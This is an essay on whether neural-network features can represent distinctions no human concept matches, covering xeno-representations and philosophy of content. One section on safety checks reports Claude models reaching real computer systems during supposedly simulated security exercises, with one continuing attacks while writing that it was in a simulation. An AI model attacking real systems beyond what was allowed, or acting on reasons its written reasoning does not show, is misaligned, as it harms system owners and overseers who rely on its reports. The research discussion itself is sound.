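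Later work addressed both parts of this idea. *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* used a network that learns the layout of a simple world to examine what the network's states represent before it has a fully objective grasp of space. *Cognition without representation?* accepts that networks process nonconceptual content that can be correct or incorrect, but denies that this counts as representation, which it says requires objective and systematic content. All of this work concerns concepts that the network lacks, and none of it requires content that theorists could not specify.

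### Non-human concepts

*Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) uses "non-conceptual content" for whatever in a network's internal representations relates to no human concept. The term covers both cases where the network fails to represent anything and cases where it represents something that people cannot access or comprehend. A state that represents nothing has no content in this report's sense, so only the second kind of case could be a feature that matches no human concept.

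Räz infers that what people cannot comprehend does not correspond to a concept. This follows only if all concepts are human ones. On Räz's own account, having a concept requires only abilities such as recognizing instances and representing some of the inferences that connect it to other concepts. A network might have those abilities for a distinction that people don't understand. Räz then sets non-conceptual content aside to study concepts that people can grasp, and so offers no evidence of how much non-conceptual content networks have.

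Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, allows for concepts that are not human. The paper calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Which concepts are human therefore changes over time. A century ago "smartphone" was not a human concept, and people who lived 100,000 years ago probably had concepts for hunting that nobody now understands. For Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions.

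Freiesleben's evidence for non-human concepts comes mainly from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, faint noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, although people see no difference in the picture. A classifier that had learned all and only human concepts would not make this mistake. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the features behind such mistakes can still reliably predict the correct answer in ordinary images. For example, a network might recognize sweaters by their typical texture, which people ignore because other cues are easier to see from a distance. Freiesleben speculates that the useful predictive concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

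This shows that networks rely on features that people don't rely on, but not that people lack concepts for them. "The texture typical of sweaters" is an intelligible phrase, and anyone who learned to spot and discuss that texture would make it a human concept by Freiesleben's definition. Adversarial examples also don't identify which part of the network is responsible, so on their own they don't meet Freiesleben's test for representation. That test is hard to meet even for familiar concepts. Freiesleben cites experiments in which removing units reduced a network's performance on a class of images by only about 8% on average.

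### Success without understanding

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, declines to attribute adversarial mistakes to non-human concepts. If a fugitive got past a police officer by wearing a little make-up, we would think the officer's ability to recognize people had failed, not that the officer had alien concepts. For Boge, a network that misclassifies a panda after a few pixels are altered has learned patterns that usually accompany pandas, but has no concept of a panda.

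Boge requires concepts to be fairly stable and to combine with other concepts, and doubts that current networks meet this standard. These networks instead have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function like concepts within some task but fail in other circumstances.

A proxy can still track something real. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a simulated pendulum's future positions from its past ones, passing the data through a layer of three units. After training, one unit tracked the pendulum's spring constant and another its damping constant, though nobody had given the network either concept. The third unit barely responded. In an experiment on simulated particle collisions, Chang and colleagues reweighted the data so that a hypothetical particle's mass no longer helped to identify it. In one version of the simulation, this change alone left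 the network doing no better than guessing.

Both networks had found quantities that physicists already understood. Boge asks what would happen if a network found one that they did not. Researchers already worry about the Clever Hans problem, in which a network succeeds by using cues that are useless elsewhere. The problem is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. In what Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", the cues are present across large bodies of data and are useful for prediction. But nobody has the concepts needed to understand them, so scientists would not know why the network's predictions succeed.

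A network could plausibly represent distinctions that no human concept matches. Physicists arrived at concepts such as spin and entanglement only after a long exchange between theory and experiment, and a network does not have to follow the same route. But Iten and colleagues could identify SciNet's two units only because they knew which quantities to plot them against. This explains why an unmatched feature would be hard to recognize, but it does not show that any network has one. If Boge is right that networks lack concepts, such a feature would also be nonconceptual in the traditional sense, because neither the network nor anyone else would have a concept for what the feature tracks.

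People might later acquire concepts they now lack, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a machine's concepts alien only if they are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. Its optimism about what people could understand is a conjecture, made without argument, that few or no alien concepts are vital to how networks behave. It points out that interpretability research could hardly proceed if researchers couldn't understand most of a model's concepts, which gives them a reason to hope the conjecture is true but isn't evidence for it.

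### Xeno-representations

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make the most detailed case that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these distinctions xeno-representations and define them with three sets:

- M contains the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them.
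- X = M \ H contains the rest, which are the xeno-representations.

Human concepts that the model does not represent are outside all three sets. X may also include distinctions that people could come to understand, so it can be larger than the set of alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues hope that research will eventually translate some members of X, which would move them into H.

The size of X depends heavily on the meaning of "adequately", which the paper does not define. A labeller who knows only colour words would call the invented feature that fires for only part of the yellow band "yellow". If an adequate label must be right about both when the feature fires and when it doesn't, "yellow" is inadequate and the feature belongs to X, presumably along with many features that have ordinary labels. If the label only has to be true of the cases where the feature fires, the feature belongs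 to H, and X shrinks to features whose strongest examples have nothing in common that anyone can see.

To belong to M, a structure must meet a stricter definition. It must track some regularity across a range of contexts and take part in the model's computation in a reproducible way. Pierucci and colleagues illustrate why this is necessary by asking what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If z_A and z_B are a model's representations of the two, its activation space contains the point ½z_A + ½z_B, but that point represents something only if the model uses it systematically.

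Pierucci and colleagues separate designation from interpretation so that researchers can study such structures before anyone can label them. Researchers designate a representation when they specify which one they are studying, by its coordinates, an identifier or the procedure that isolates it. They interpret it when they say in human concepts what distinction it encodes. A labeller who can say only "whatever this feature responds to" has designated the feature without interpreting it. Designation is enough for much research, because researchers can measure when the feature is active, which other features are close to it and what happens when its value changes.

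Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available labelling methods give weak or unstable descriptions of it, although the structure itself is stable.

The test for the second sign compares the model's output Y when the feature has some value f with its output when researchers shift that value by an amount δ:

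P(Y | do(F = f + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(F = f))

F is the feature's activation, and "do" marks an intervention. They should also shift the activations by the same amount in random directions, since any disturbance of that size might have a similar effect. The output need not be familiar. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a feature might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

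The first two signs are evidence about the network, but the third also depends on the labellers. The invented colour feature would show all three if one labeller called it "yellow", another "gold" and another "amber", even though a physicist could label it correctly. A feature that responds to both cats and cars might also get unstable labels, depending on which examples each labeller saw, even though everyone has both concepts. The signs can therefore identify candidates worth studying but cannot confirm that no concept fits them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

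They have not found a xeno-representation, and the examples in their catalogue are hypothetical. The first, which they call an "Echoid", makes distant positions in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They say people could describe this regularity completely, so it is a poor example of a distinction that no human concept matches.

A better example is an imagined feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how to read a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. All of these overturn an expectation, but the feature might track a more exact relation that "overturned expectation" only approximates. People would then be like someone who sees the shade red27 but has only the concept red. Pierucci and colleagues also imagine a model that treats several apparently unrelated internal states as interchangeable.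 Researchers could confirm this by swapping the states and finding that later computation hardly changed, even if they couldn't say what the states had in common.

The paper's reasons for expecting real cases are indirect. Mathematical results show that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and those results don't require the intermediate steps to make sense to people. This allows for distinctions that no human concept matches, but doesn't show that networks represent any. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large part of M to overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

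The expectation is stronger for systems that learn from something else. An electronic nose, for example, records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, which is not how people experience smells. A network trained on those recordings may find useful distinctions that no human sense can detect.

Systems that train together may also move away from human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a reward for completing a task. Their messages remained useful to them but drifted from ordinary language. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that joint training could likewise favour internal distinctions that help agents coordinate, whether or not people can interpret them. The drift in messages partly supports this suggestion, but it does not establish that the agents' concepts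 changed, because agents can express familiar concepts in an unfamiliar code.

### Does counting distinctions help?

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than finite descriptions. Let Z be the set of all possible states of one layer. Any distinction sorts these states into two groups, so it corresponds to a subset of Z. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. There are infinitely many such strings, but we can arrange them in a single list. If Z is infinite, we cannot list all its subsets this way.

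Georg Cantor's diagonal method shows why. Each description dₙ on the list can be paired with a different state zₙ. We can then build a subset P that includes zₙ exactly when the subset that dₙ describes leaves it out. P disagrees with every dₙ about zₙ, so no description on the list describes P.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies equally to a thermostat whose reading can be any real number between 0 and 40 degrees. There are more sets of readings than finite descriptions, so some sets have no description. Yet the thermostat uses only one distinction, between readings below 20 degrees and the rest, and people understand it. Counting the distinctions that someone could draw among a system's states doesn't show which ones the system uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and treat what trained models represent as an empirical question.

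Every distinction that a real network can use has a finite description. The network computes each feature from finitely many stored numbers of limited precision, and writing out that computation describes exactly when the feature exceeds a given threshold. P has no description in the language that the proof starts with, but a richer language could include a term for it.

Pierucci and colleagues recognize that real networks have finitely many states, so the gap is a matter of how long a description must be. A network with N states has 2ᴺ possible distinctions. Someone could describe any of them by listing the states on one side, but the list might be impossibly long. For example, a layer of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary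 text. Even if each described a different distinction, they would cover less than 1/2²⁴ of the total, or about one in 17 million.

However, the distinctions a network learns are not a random sample of these. Suppose a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the ten values and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Its ten weights and threshold, at 16 bits each, take up 176 bits. Together with a short statement of the rule, they fully describe the distinction the unit draws. So every distinction such a unit can draw is among the tiny minority with short descriptions. A feature deep in a large model may depend on billions of numbers, and a description of that length would be useless to a reader. Whether people can find a shorter one, in terms they can think with, depends on what the model has learned, and we can't find that out by counting subsets.

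Using finite descriptions to separate H from X also creates a problem. The paper gives "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t" as an example of a finite description. Researchers could write "states that this procedure detects" for any feature they can locate. If a finite description were enough to put a feature in H, no feature that anyone had isolated could be a xeno-representation. If it isn't enough, a feature can have a finite description and still belong to X, so a shortage of finite descriptions is not what makes something a xeno-representation.

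### Safety checks with fixed categories

Features that match no human concept would matter for safety because tests of AI models usually look for behaviour that people have defined in advance, such as deception, power-seeking or deliberate underperformance. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a model's actions could depend on a distinction outside these categories, perhaps one that relates oversight, the available tools and how much of the task is complete. People might still recognize the resulting harm, such as a stolen password, but fail to predict it because their tests never produced the combination that triggers it. The model's own explanations might not reveal the distinction either. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real computer systems during supposedly simulated security exercises. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that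 it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence to the contrary, and making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not present this as evidence of a xeno-representation, since a familiar distinction could also have guided the model without appearing in its reasoning. They propose that safety researchers search for stable features that predict a model's actions, even if nobody can label them. An alarm based on such a feature could detect behaviour that existing categories miss, but engineers would have to learn from past cases which activations were dangerous.

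## The argument that content nobody can state is indeterminate

Pierucci and colleagues assume that a feature can encode a definite distinction before anyone can put it into words. Some philosophers have argued against a similar assumption about animals. If nobody can say exactly what a dog believes, there may be no fact about what it believes, and the same could be true of a feature that nobody can label.

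### The dog and the bank president

The best-known version of this argument is in *Thought and talk* (1975), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If the master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of a bank, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Davidson thinks we have no real idea how to answer these questions or even make sense of them. We can draw such distinctions for people because they talk. For example, someone may believe that Scott did not write *Waverley* without doubting that Scott is Scott.

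Behaviour without speech tells us much less. When a man takes an apple and leaves a pear, he may be choosing the apple, the red thing or whatever is on his left. Repeated trials make some explanations more plausible, but it is still hard to tell which options he counts as the same.

Davidson admits that this is not yet an argument against animal thought. It shows at most that, without speech, the evidence would support many explanations equally well. The dog might still believe one thing in particular, even if the evidence underdetermines what it is. So Davidson adds that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that the contrast between true and false belief arises only among creatures that interpret speech.

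Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who stayed silent, and that we can interpret much of what animals do in the same way. Roskies suspects that Davidson conflates whether a creature has beliefs with whether we have good enough evidence to ascribe them. *Animal Belief* (2000) defends Davidson's conclusion but finds his argument for it inadequate. In any case, the argument concerns beliefs. Nobody supposes that early human vision must understand the possibility of error to detect edges, so there is no reason to require this of a network feature.

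### Knowing what triggers a response

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog called Fido who sees his master bury a meaty bone and then paws at the spot. We would naturally say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone in the yard, but he knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein. We would not say that a person this ignorant about bones had beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so it seems we cannot say what Fido believes.

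The philosopher David Armstrong thought that this was only a gap in our knowledge, which generations of animal psychologists might fill. Stich supposes that they succeed and discover a list of geometric, chemical and other properties, P₁ to Pₙ, such that Fido treats an object as a bone when and only when it has all of them. When Fido sees such an object, "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" is still wrong, for the same reasons as before. "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him with properties P₁ to Pₙ" is even worse, because only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. So even a complete account of what triggers Fido's response would not give us a sentence that states his belief.

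Stich explains this by arguing that we can comfortably ascribe a specific content only to someone whose related beliefs are largely like our own. Ascriptions of content therefore measure the subject's similarity to whoever makes them, and they gradually become harder to make as the subject becomes less like us. Davidson had made a similar point about ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. He questioned how sure we can be that they were thinking about the earth if they didn't know that it is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star. Davidson thinks the problem is that they had too few true beliefs about it. Stich thinks that agreement with us matters more than truth, although the two views nearly coincide if most of our beliefs are true.

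Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs. If every belief had to have a content that we could state, a future scientist teaching a theory unlike anything we know would not be expressing any beliefs, which is absurd. It would also be odd for a science of behaviour to classify states by how much their owners resemble us. But accepting beliefs whose content nobody can state raises a problem too. The belief that snow is white is true if snow is white. For a belief that we can't put in this form, there is no obvious account of what would make it true or false. Stich adds that if we revised the concept of belief for scientific use, content would be one of the first things we would drop. Researchers could likewise refer to unmatched features without assigning them any content.

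### The argument applied to features

Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, reconstructs the objection from Stich and Davidson in two premises. The first is that ascribing beliefs to animals is vacuous unless something counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another. The second is that nothing counts as this, because animals have no language. Glock argued in *Agency, intelligence and reasons in animals* (2019) that higher animals can act intelligently and for reasons, but he says that nobody has ever rebutted this objection.

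A language model does not lack language in the way a dog does, so the second premise has to change. What an unmatched feature lacks is an expression that fits it. The argument then becomes:

1. It is empty to say that a feature represents something unless some fact makes it represent one thing and not another.
2. The inputs that activate the feature, the training that produced it and the effects it has are all compatible with several different contents.
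3. Apart from these, only an interpretation in language could single out one content.
4. No language has an expression that fits an unmatched feature.
5. So no fact makes an unmatched feature represent one thing and not another, and it is empty to say that it represents something.

Premise 3 is the least obvious. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, offers a way to support it. Davidson asks whether there could be a language that was largely true but that we could not translate at all. According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must produce a statement of this form for each of its sentences:

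s is true if and only if p

Here s describes the sentence and p translates it into the language of the theory. If s describes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", p is "snow is white". When we cannot translate a language, we have nothing to put in place of p. Davidson thinks that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation.

Similar reasoning applies to features, because content determines when a state is correct. To state the content of a feature's firing, we must complete the sentence "this firing is correct if and only if...". If we have no words to complete it, perhaps we do not understand what it would be for the firing to be correct.

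A more capable model could not easily help us interpret such a feature. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would then have to ask how we knew the Saturnians were translating anything. We would have the same doubt about a model's report that it understood a feature if it could explain the feature only in terms nobody could follow.

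However, Davidson accepts that one language may contain predicates with no match in another. We can make sense of such gaps when they are local, because we can translate most of the rest. An unmatched feature in a network with many well-labelled features is a local gap. Researchers can also pick out the network's inputs and say which ones activate the feature, so they have the common objects that Davidson thinks such comparisons require. *Thought and talk* even allows for thoughts that there are no words for. Davidson's reasoning is therefore a serious problem only for a network that has almost nothing in common with us. A network trained on readings from an electronic nose might come closer to this than one trained on English text.

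Stich's reasoning depends on the conceptual constraint, which nonconceptualists drop for perception. He rejects the list P₁ to Pₙ because Fido lacks the concepts in it. Without the constraint, "light of 583 to 586 nanometres" can specify the content of the invented colour feature even if the network has no concepts from physics. An unmatched feature might need a far longer list, but the length would not show that the feature has no content. The list does not settle whether the feature should respond to everything that triggers it.

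### Is a fact missing, or only evidence?

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" also fit, because the linguist cannot point to any one of these things without pointing to the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one would help only if the linguist already knew which word meant "same". Quine thought the linguist could always keep an odd translation of "gavagai" by translating other words differently. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

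Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, finds a similar problem in network dissection, which compares the parts of images that most activate a neuron with regions that another program has labelled. The method suggested that a network trained to recognize scenes such as hangars and airfields had learned to detect aeroplanes. But the network may have been detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane. The program can also choose only from a fixed set of labels, so even the best match may be wrong.

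Räz calls the aeroplane case a version of Quine's indeterminacy, but this seems too strong. Some shiny tubes with bars are not aeroplanes, and researchers could test the network with a picture of one. Räz's broader point is that meaning is underdetermined, because a sample of the things that fall under a concept fits many possible meanings. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses. One generates images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, while another looks for a direction in activation space that separates a user's examples from random images. Räz also suggests testing these methods on artificial data with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects. These remedies make sense if there is a fact about meaning to discover, since otherwise agreement between methods could not be evidence about it.

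Researchers can also test a network more thoroughly than they can test a dog or Davidson's man with his apple. They can present a red pear on the left and a green apple on the right as often as they like, with the network starting from the same state each time, and measure whether a feature responds the same way to two inputs. More testing can therefore remove much of the underdetermination.

Even if researchers had measured the invented colour feature's response to every wavelength, they would still not know whether its lack of response at 575 nanometres was an error, because the measurements would be consistent with the feature representing either yellow or the narrower band. If a fact about the feature's training or function settles the question, as it does according to several theories of content, premise 2 is false. If no fact settles it, the feature's content is indeterminate between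 yellow and the narrower band.

Another ambiguity is closer to Quine's rabbit example. Light with a wavelength of 583 to 586 nanometres consists of photons with an energy of about 2.116 to 2.127 electronvolts, because wavelength and energy determine each other. No light could activate a detector for one range and not a detector for the other. This ambiguity does little harm, since any firing that is correct under one description is also correct under the other. Premise 1 is plausible only if "one thing and not another" means contents with different correctness conditions. Otherwise, the premise would make it empty to say that the feature represents anything, even after we had settled exactly when its firings were correct.

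*Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures* (2003), a chapter in José Luis Bermúdez's *Thinking Without Words*, recognizes both parts of this problem in animals. It links a belief to a state of affairs, which it calls the belief's utility condition. This is only a first step, because a creature can apprehend the same state of affairs in many ways. To have a belief about its master, a dog may need to think of him in a particular way. If a feature only has to be correct or mistaken, linking it to a state of affairs may be enough.

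### Determinate but impossible to put into words

The philosopher Jacob Beck accepts that we cannot say precisely what animals think, but does not conclude that their thoughts have no definite content. *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck 2019) describes a chimpanzee called Sarah. She chose a stick over a key when researchers showed her a person struggling to reach some bananas, and the key when the person was stuck in a cage. The researchers concluded that Sarah had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others doubted that these human concepts fitted her, and hundreds of later studies have not ended the disagreement. Teaching Sarah a simple language did not help, because nobody could say exactly what her words meant.

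Beck considers four explanations for this difficulty in a 2013 paper, which Danón discusses in detail in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* (2016). One is that researchers have not had enough time. Beck rejects this because forty years of research have greatly improved our knowledge of animal cognition without bringing us closer to sentences that state its contents precisely. Another is that animals cannot speak. Beck replies that experiments can take the place of conversation. For example, we can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by repeatedly offering both. Davidson's apple example shows that such experiments need careful design, but not that they are impossible.

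Beck prefers to explain the difficulty of stating animal thoughts by their format, which differs from that of sentences. He also considers whether their contents are simply unfamiliar, but he doubts that this accounts for the difficulty. Historians of philosophy deal with unfamiliar contents too, for instance when they try to work out what Aristotle meant by *psyche*.

We translate a sentence largely by translating its words. If the parts of an animal's thought do not correspond to words, we have no words to translate the thought into. Beck compares this to putting the *Mona Lisa* into words. The description "a woman smirking slyly" does not specify which sly smirk. A list of the colours at thousands of points would let someone reproduce the picture, but the painting depicts a woman, not coloured points. Similarly, writing out the computation behind a feature need not reveal what the feature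 represents.

Danón replies that format explains some of these difficulties and unfamiliar content explains others. A dog may group together things that no human concept groups together. It may also represent bones as something to eat but not as parts of a skeleton. Our words would then distort the dog's thoughts because our words express different contents.

Danón's explanation is often better for features. A single feature that is either above or below a threshold has very little internal structure, so a mismatch of format is unlikely to be the main reason nobody can label it. Format may matter more when the feature is a position on a curved surface where nearby positions represent similar values.

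Beck's view requires giving up premise 3, because it treats animal thoughts as definite even though no interpretation in language captures them. This position is coherent, but harder to defend than the comparison with the *Mona Lisa* suggests. We can see the smile, so we know that the painting shows a particular smile, and we can think of it as "that smile". But a labeller may see nothing in common among the examples that activate an unmatched feature most strongly. Someone who thinks the feature still has a definite content needs to explain what gives it that content.

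### Concepts beyond human reach

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that there could be concepts human beings could never grasp. He imagined a world in which everyone had a permanent mental age of nine and could not understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of these people reasoned like Davidson and concluded that nothing was beyond their understanding, that person would be wrong. Nagel thought we might be in the same position relative to beings with greater abilities than ours.

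A follower of Davidson can point out that Nagel's imagined people share many beliefs with us, so translation does not fail totally. The example still casts doubt on any version of premise 3 that ties content to what present labellers can say, because an adult could state the content of Gödel's theorem even if nobody in Nagel's imagined world could. If an interpretation by someone with greater abilities also counts, premise 4 must become the claim that no possible language has an expression for the feature, and no number of failures by human labellers could establish that.

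Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, apply the issue to AI. They imagine that lifespans in a community are falling and that a system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else for the cause. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. These may share something that people have no concept for and that fits no existing category such as disease or violence. People would at least know that the system had picked out a category. They might know less about what a system was doing if it made maps and kept redesigning its methods, because they might eventually not recognize its output as a map.

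Cappelen and Dever give two replies to the idea that Davidson's method of interpretation would always produce a translation. One is that we might recognize that a system sorts things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its groupings. This is plausible, but Davidson already allowed that this could happen with individual predicates.

Cappelen and Dever put more weight on the other reply, that the method may not apply to AI at all. The method requires an interpreter to work out someone's beliefs and desires along with the meaning of their words, and current systems may have no desires and only something like beliefs. But a follower of Davidson could equally conclude from this that such systems have no content. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that to resist this conclusion, they need an account of content that depends less on what human beings are like.

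They also suggest ways to manage without an exact translation. "Ouch" expresses pain, whereas "I am in pain" reports it, but someone who treats the first as the second will still understand a good deal. We might similarly look for a concept of our own that plays much the same role as an AI's unfamiliar one. Or we could coin a word, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", and stipulate that it applies to whatever the system's category applies to. If any expression will do, such a word makes premise 4 false. But it does not settle whether it is an error for the invented colour feature not to activate at 575 nanometres, so the new word would be just as indeterminate as the feature.

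### Would labelled features lose their content too?

Only premise 4 distinguishes unmatched features from labelled ones. Suppose an image classifier has a feature that researchers label "dog". If premise 2 is true, the feature's inputs, training and effects are also compatible with other contents, such as "dog-like shape". The label records one of these interpretations without changing anything in the network. Quine also thought his argument applied to a speaker's own language, so the labeller's word "dog" would be open to the same odd interpretations as "gavagai".

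The feature also does badly by Stich's standard. An image classifier may have no information about what dogs eat or how they reproduce, and we would hesitate to say that a person who knew so little had beliefs about dogs. A language model does better because it connects dogs with animals, barking and vets. If similarity to our own beliefs determines content, then content comes in degrees and depends on the rest of the network as well as on the feature. An unmatched feature in a language model might then be easier to interpret than a labelled feature in a simple classifier.

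Anyone who uses the argument against unmatched features must therefore either accept that labelled features have no determinate content or give up premise 2. In the first case, a feature labelled "deception" does not represent deception, however well it predicts what a model will do. If they give up premise 2 and say that causes, training or function settle the content of labelled features, unmatched features might have content for the same reason.

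The remaining option is interpretationism, which Roskies describes as the view that the best interpretation of a creature determines the contents of its states. Interpretationism could separate labelled features from unmatched ones, but only if the interpreters are the people now available. The content of the invented colour feature would then depend on how much physics its labellers knew. If the best interpretation can come from any possible interpreter, a feature that nobody has yet labelled may still have content.

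## Fixing content by causes, function and training

The argument drawn from Davidson and Stich assumes that only an interpretation in language could single out one content for a feature. Externalists reject that assumption. They hold that what a state represents depends at least partly on its relations to things outside the system, such as what caused it and what made it useful in the past. Those relations can exist even if nobody has a concept of the things involved, so a feature could have a definite content that nobody can state.

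### Why causes are not enough

The simplest externalist theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample in which someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If both cats and crumpled paper can cause the resulting state, then on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so it was correct when the paper caused it. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the theory implies that no state can ever be mistaken.

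Most externalists solve this problem by appealing to functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the usual account, this is because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which explains why animals have hearts now. A heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state might have the function of occurring when a cat is present, even if it sometimes occurs when there is only paper. Theories that derive content from functions are called teleosemantic. The functions come from history, and nobody has to have intended them.

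### Four recipes for content

The standard test case is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. In the frog's natural habitat, this usually gets it a fly. When a small, dark object moves past, a state in the frog's visual system, R, becomes active and triggers the tongue.

Fred Dretske's account of representation starts with indication. R indicates C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. It would no longer indicate this if people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them. Indication allows no errors, so Dretske adds that R represents C only if it has the function of indicating C. R gets this function when some process, such as learning, recruits it to control a movement because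 it indicates C. Once that process is over, R can occur without C, and it then misrepresents.

On Ruth Millikan's account, what a signal represents depends on its consumers, the systems that use it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash represents what had to be true on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive, namely that there was danger. The splash doesn't have to be reliable, as long as there was danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. It fed the frog only when there was food where the tongue landed, so R represents frog food.

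In Karen Neander's theory, content depends instead on the system that produces the signal. The signal represents whatever that system has the function of responding to by producing it. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It is not sensitive to nutritional value, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The frog's signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving.

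Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, begins with the task that a system performs. A task function is an outcome that the system achieves from various starting points and despite disturbances, and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has helped to make stable. A designer's intentions can also give a system a task function. The frog's task is catching flies. For Shea, a state's content is fixed by the correlation that most directly explains how the system succeeds at its task. R correlates both with a pattern of shadow on the retina and with a fly at a certain position. The shadow helps explain the catch only because shadows correlate with flies, whereas the fly's position explains it directly. So R represents, roughly, that there is a fly at that position.

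None of these recipes depends on the frog's concepts, or on anyone else's. A theorist needs words to state the result, but under Millikan's recipe R would represent food even if nobody had ever had a concept of food.

### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing?

When R is mistaken depends on which candidate it represents. Suppose the frog snaps at a black pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. R is mistaken if it represents a fly or food, but correct if it represents something small, dark and moving, even though the frog gets no food. Neander's theory still allows for other mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of its brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

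Part of the difficulty is deciding which link in the chain of causes R represents. A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern activates R. Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to magnetic north and steer them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In that case the internal magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

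Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature can represent the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signs would serve equally well as the content. Barry Loewer replied that the list is finite after all, because learning ends when the creature dies. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour. Neander's solution is simpler. The frog's visual system responds to the object by responding to light from it, not the other way round, so the response to the light is a means of responding to the object, and the object is the content.

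Properties that always occur together raise a different problem. Jerry Fodor argued that if all the flies in the frog's habitat were small, dark, moving things, and all such things were flies, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, so natural selection would not determine which of them R was for. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and a property affects it only if it makes a difference to what happens. Shea points out that being small and black did not cause anything to nourish a frog.

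This reply works against Fodor but doesn't settle the disagreement between Neander and Millikan. Detecting small, dark, moving things let frogs catch them, which fed the frogs, which helped them reproduce. Every step contributed to selection. Neander takes the content from the step that activates R, and Millikan takes it from the step that benefits the frog. Biologists could know the whole history of frogs and still disagree about which step determines the content, because they would be disagreeing about what content is.

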